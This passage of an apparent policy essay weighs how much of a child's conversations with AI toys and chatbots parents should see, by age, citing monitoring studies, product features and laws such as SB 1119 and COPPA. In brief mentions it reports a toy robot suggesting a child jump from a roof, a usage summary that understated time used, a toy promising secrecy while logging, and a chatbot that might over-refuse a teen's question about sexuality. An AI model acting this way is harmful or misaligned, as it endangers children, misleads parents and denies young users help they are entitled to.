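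Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues followed 497 Dutch teenagers and their parents for three years, starting when the teenagers were about 13, in *I Still Haven't Found What I'm Looking For* (2013). When teenagers reported that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents knew less about their lives a year later, and growing secrecy seemed to explain part of the link. Because the parents' knowledge declined after the intrusion, this is better evidence than a single survey that snooping leaves parents knowing less, although families in which parents snoop may differ in other ways.

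Evidence on monitoring software supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In *A Matter of Control or Safety?* (2018), Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues surveyed 215 pairs of parents and teenagers. Teenagers whose parents used control apps reported more online risks, such as harassment and unwanted explicit content, but some parents may have installed the apps because of earlier trouble. In *Safety vs. Surveillance* (2018), the same research group analysed 736 reviews of such apps by children and teenagers, and 76% gave a single star. People who post reviews are often angry, so the percentage is a poor measure of what teenagers in general think. But the reviewers complained specifically that the apps were too restrictive, invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents.

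Some schools use comparable alerts, from software that scans pupils' computer activity for signs of suicide risk. In a 2023 RAND study, school staff described at-risk students whom they would have missed without the software, but the researchers found little evidence about its accuracy. Such monitoring may also make students less open. In a 2021 poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, about six in ten students said they did not share their true thoughts online because they knew they were being monitored.

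None of these studies of teenagers involved a chatbot, but they give good reason to doubt that full transcripts of a fifteen-year-old's chats would keep parents better informed for long. They don't show how a five-year-old reacts when a parent reads a toy's log, so the case for or against logs for younger children has to be made on other grounds.

### What parents can see now

| Product | What the company shows a parent |
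|---|---|
| Curio's toys | Full transcripts, as the child talks |
| Meta's chatbots on Facebook and Instagram | Summaries of a teenager's chats |
| Miko 3 | A summary of use, which understated the time in a test |
| ChatGPT | No conversations; alerts in a few serious situations |

The differences in what these companies show parents do not match the children's ages. Curio shows parents everything, which suits a three-year-old, but it sells toys for children up to 12. Miko's summary tells the parent of a five-year-old too little, because it would not reveal that the robot had suggested jumping from a roof.

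OpenAI introduced its parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the teenager has to agree. The teenager's account then gets stricter limits on content such as graphic material and romantic or violent role play, which only the parent can relax, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. But teenagers can switch the controls off, as Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reported at the launch. Since August 2026 OpenAI has automatically moved anyone it estimates to be under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens, a version described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. A teenager who unlinks should therefore keep some protections, but the parent stops receiving alerts.

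When OpenAI's software detects a possible risk of serious self-harm, trained reviewers look at the case before the company contacts a parent. According to a blog post by the security company Bitdefender, parents learn that their child may have mentioned self-harm and get suggestions for starting a conversation, but the alert leaves out the teenager's exact words. If OpenAI cannot reach a parent and thinks the teenager is in danger, it may contact the police. In July 2026 the company said it would also tell linked parents when it bans a teenager for breaking its rules on violence (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*).

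This design keeps a teenager's words from the parents, but someone at OpenAI may have read them. It also depends on the software detecting an emergency. Common Sense Media ran 450 prompts through ChatGPT and received only two parent alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The ratio fairly measures missed alerts only if most of the prompts described an emergency. Even so, parents take a risk if they assume that no alert means all is well.

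OpenAI may have to change a setting in California that by default lets it use a linked teenager's conversations to improve its models, as described in its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. From July 2027, SB 1119 will bar companies from using a child's personal information beyond what is necessary for purposes such as providing the service and keeping it safe. OpenAI could argue that improving its models is part of maintaining the product, but it would have difficulty showing that this use of the conversations is necessary.

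### Four hard cases

A nine-year-old might tell a plush rocket that her father hits her, and the app on his phone could show him the transcript within seconds. SB 1119 addresses part of this problem by letting a company withhold a self-harm alert that would put the child in serious danger, and by letting a chatbot give a child suitable information about abuse. But these provisions do not cover the ordinary log, and no American rule reviewed here requires a toy company to hide such a disclosure from the account holder. COPPA gives the father a right to see the data, whereas a company in Britain could cite the child's best interests to justify withholding it. The safest design would keep suspected disclosures of abuse out of the log and have the toy encourage the child to tell a teacher or another adult she trusts. The software would sometimes hide a harmless remark by mistake, but that seems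 a minor drawback.

Suppose a fourteen-year-old asks a chatbot whether he might be gay. His question doesn't justify an alert under SB 1119, and OpenAI's published criteria would not produce one either. A summary that listed "sexuality" among the week's topics could reveal as much as a transcript, so summaries need categories that don't give away such questions. The New York law's ban on output that describes sexually explicit conduct should not cover his question, but a cautious company might refuse anything close to the subject, which would leave him with a worse answer from somewhere else.

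Even a good detector will raise many false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose there are a million linked teenagers, of whom 1,000 are at serious risk in a given week. The software catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or 9,990 teenagers. Only about one alert in twelve would be right. If human reviewers then rejected nine out of ten of the false alarms and none of the real ones, nearly half of the remaining alerts would be right. But the reviewers would have read the private messages of almost 11,000 teenagers.

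A false alarm can also do harm. A girl whose sad short story triggers an alert comes home to frightened parents, and may decide not to use the chatbot, or the crisis line it recommends, when she needs help. Leaving her words out of the alert protects her privacy but makes it harder for her parents to see that the alarm was false. SB 1119 helps by requiring that the child be told a parent is being notified, so she can explain first.

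A toy may promise to keep a child's secrets while its app sends the transcript to her parents. Neither California nor New York directly bans this. California forbids a chatbot to tell a child to conceal her use, and New York forbids it to encourage secrecy about the conversations, but the toy's promise concerns only its own conduct. The FTC could treat the promise as deceptive, and the UK Children's code requires a sign to the child when a parent is monitoring her.

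### A log at five, a summary at eleven, an alert at fifteen

A company could build these differences into its default settings. The scheme below starts with full parental access and reduces it as the child grows, though alerts about serious danger would continue at every age.

| Age | What a parent sees | Rules that support it | Where the rules run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The full log, deleted after a few weeks | COPPA's right of access; the UN committee's acceptance that a parent can know on behalf of a very young child | No rule requires a log, or keeps a disclosure about a parent out of it |
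| 11 | Time spent, broad topics, and any dangerous answer from the AI | The convention's evolving capacities; the UK code's advice on growing privacy | COPPA lets a parent ask for everything |
| 15 | Alerts only, without the child's words | SB 1119's notice to parent and child; the UN committee's test of proportionate monitoring | California does not require the alert, or let the child refuse a parent's request for the data |

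When a child is five, the log mainly lets parents check on the toy. The child cannot tell whether the toy's advice is dangerous, and parents cannot rely on the company's filters to catch everything. The toy should still tell her that her parents can read what she says. Storing the log on a parent's phone would avoid creating another database like Bondu's.

The parent of an eleven-year-old still needs to know if the AI has said something dangerous, but does not need to read about the child's quarrel with a friend. The company could show the parent the AI's bad answer in full and leave out the child's messages, provided the answer does not repeat them. Under COPPA this can only be a default, because the company must hand over the rest if a parent insists. SB 1119 leaves room for this approach, since a summary is a transparency tool. In Britain, the company would also have to consider whether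 the child understands her data rights well enough to use them herself.

The fifteen-year-old's setting is close to what OpenAI already does, with two changes. His parents should not be able to replace alerts with a transcript unless there is evidence of danger, and they should get a brief notice if he turns off alerts by unlinking his account. An earlier draft of SB 1119 required prompt notice when a child disabled a parental control, but the signed text does not mention such a notice. The signed law lets his parents block the chatbot until he turns 16. It has almost no other provisions that give children more independence as they get older.

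Age is a crude measure of a child's capacity. A mature ten-year-old may be ready for the second setting, and a fifteen-year-old recovering from a suicide attempt may need closer supervision for a while. Parents should be able to move a setting one step in either direction, as long as the child is told and can see when the change will end. None of these laws provides for this.

The scheme also depends on the device identifying which child is talking. In a family with a five-year-old and a fifteen-year-old, a kitchen speaker that logs everything the younger child says will record the older one too. Voice recognition could tell them apart, but it would require storing voiceprints. It would be simpler to keep full logs only for toys that belong to the youngest child, and no log at all for a shared speaker. The parents would then know less about what the five-year-old asks in the kitchen, but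 an adult is more likely to be listening there.
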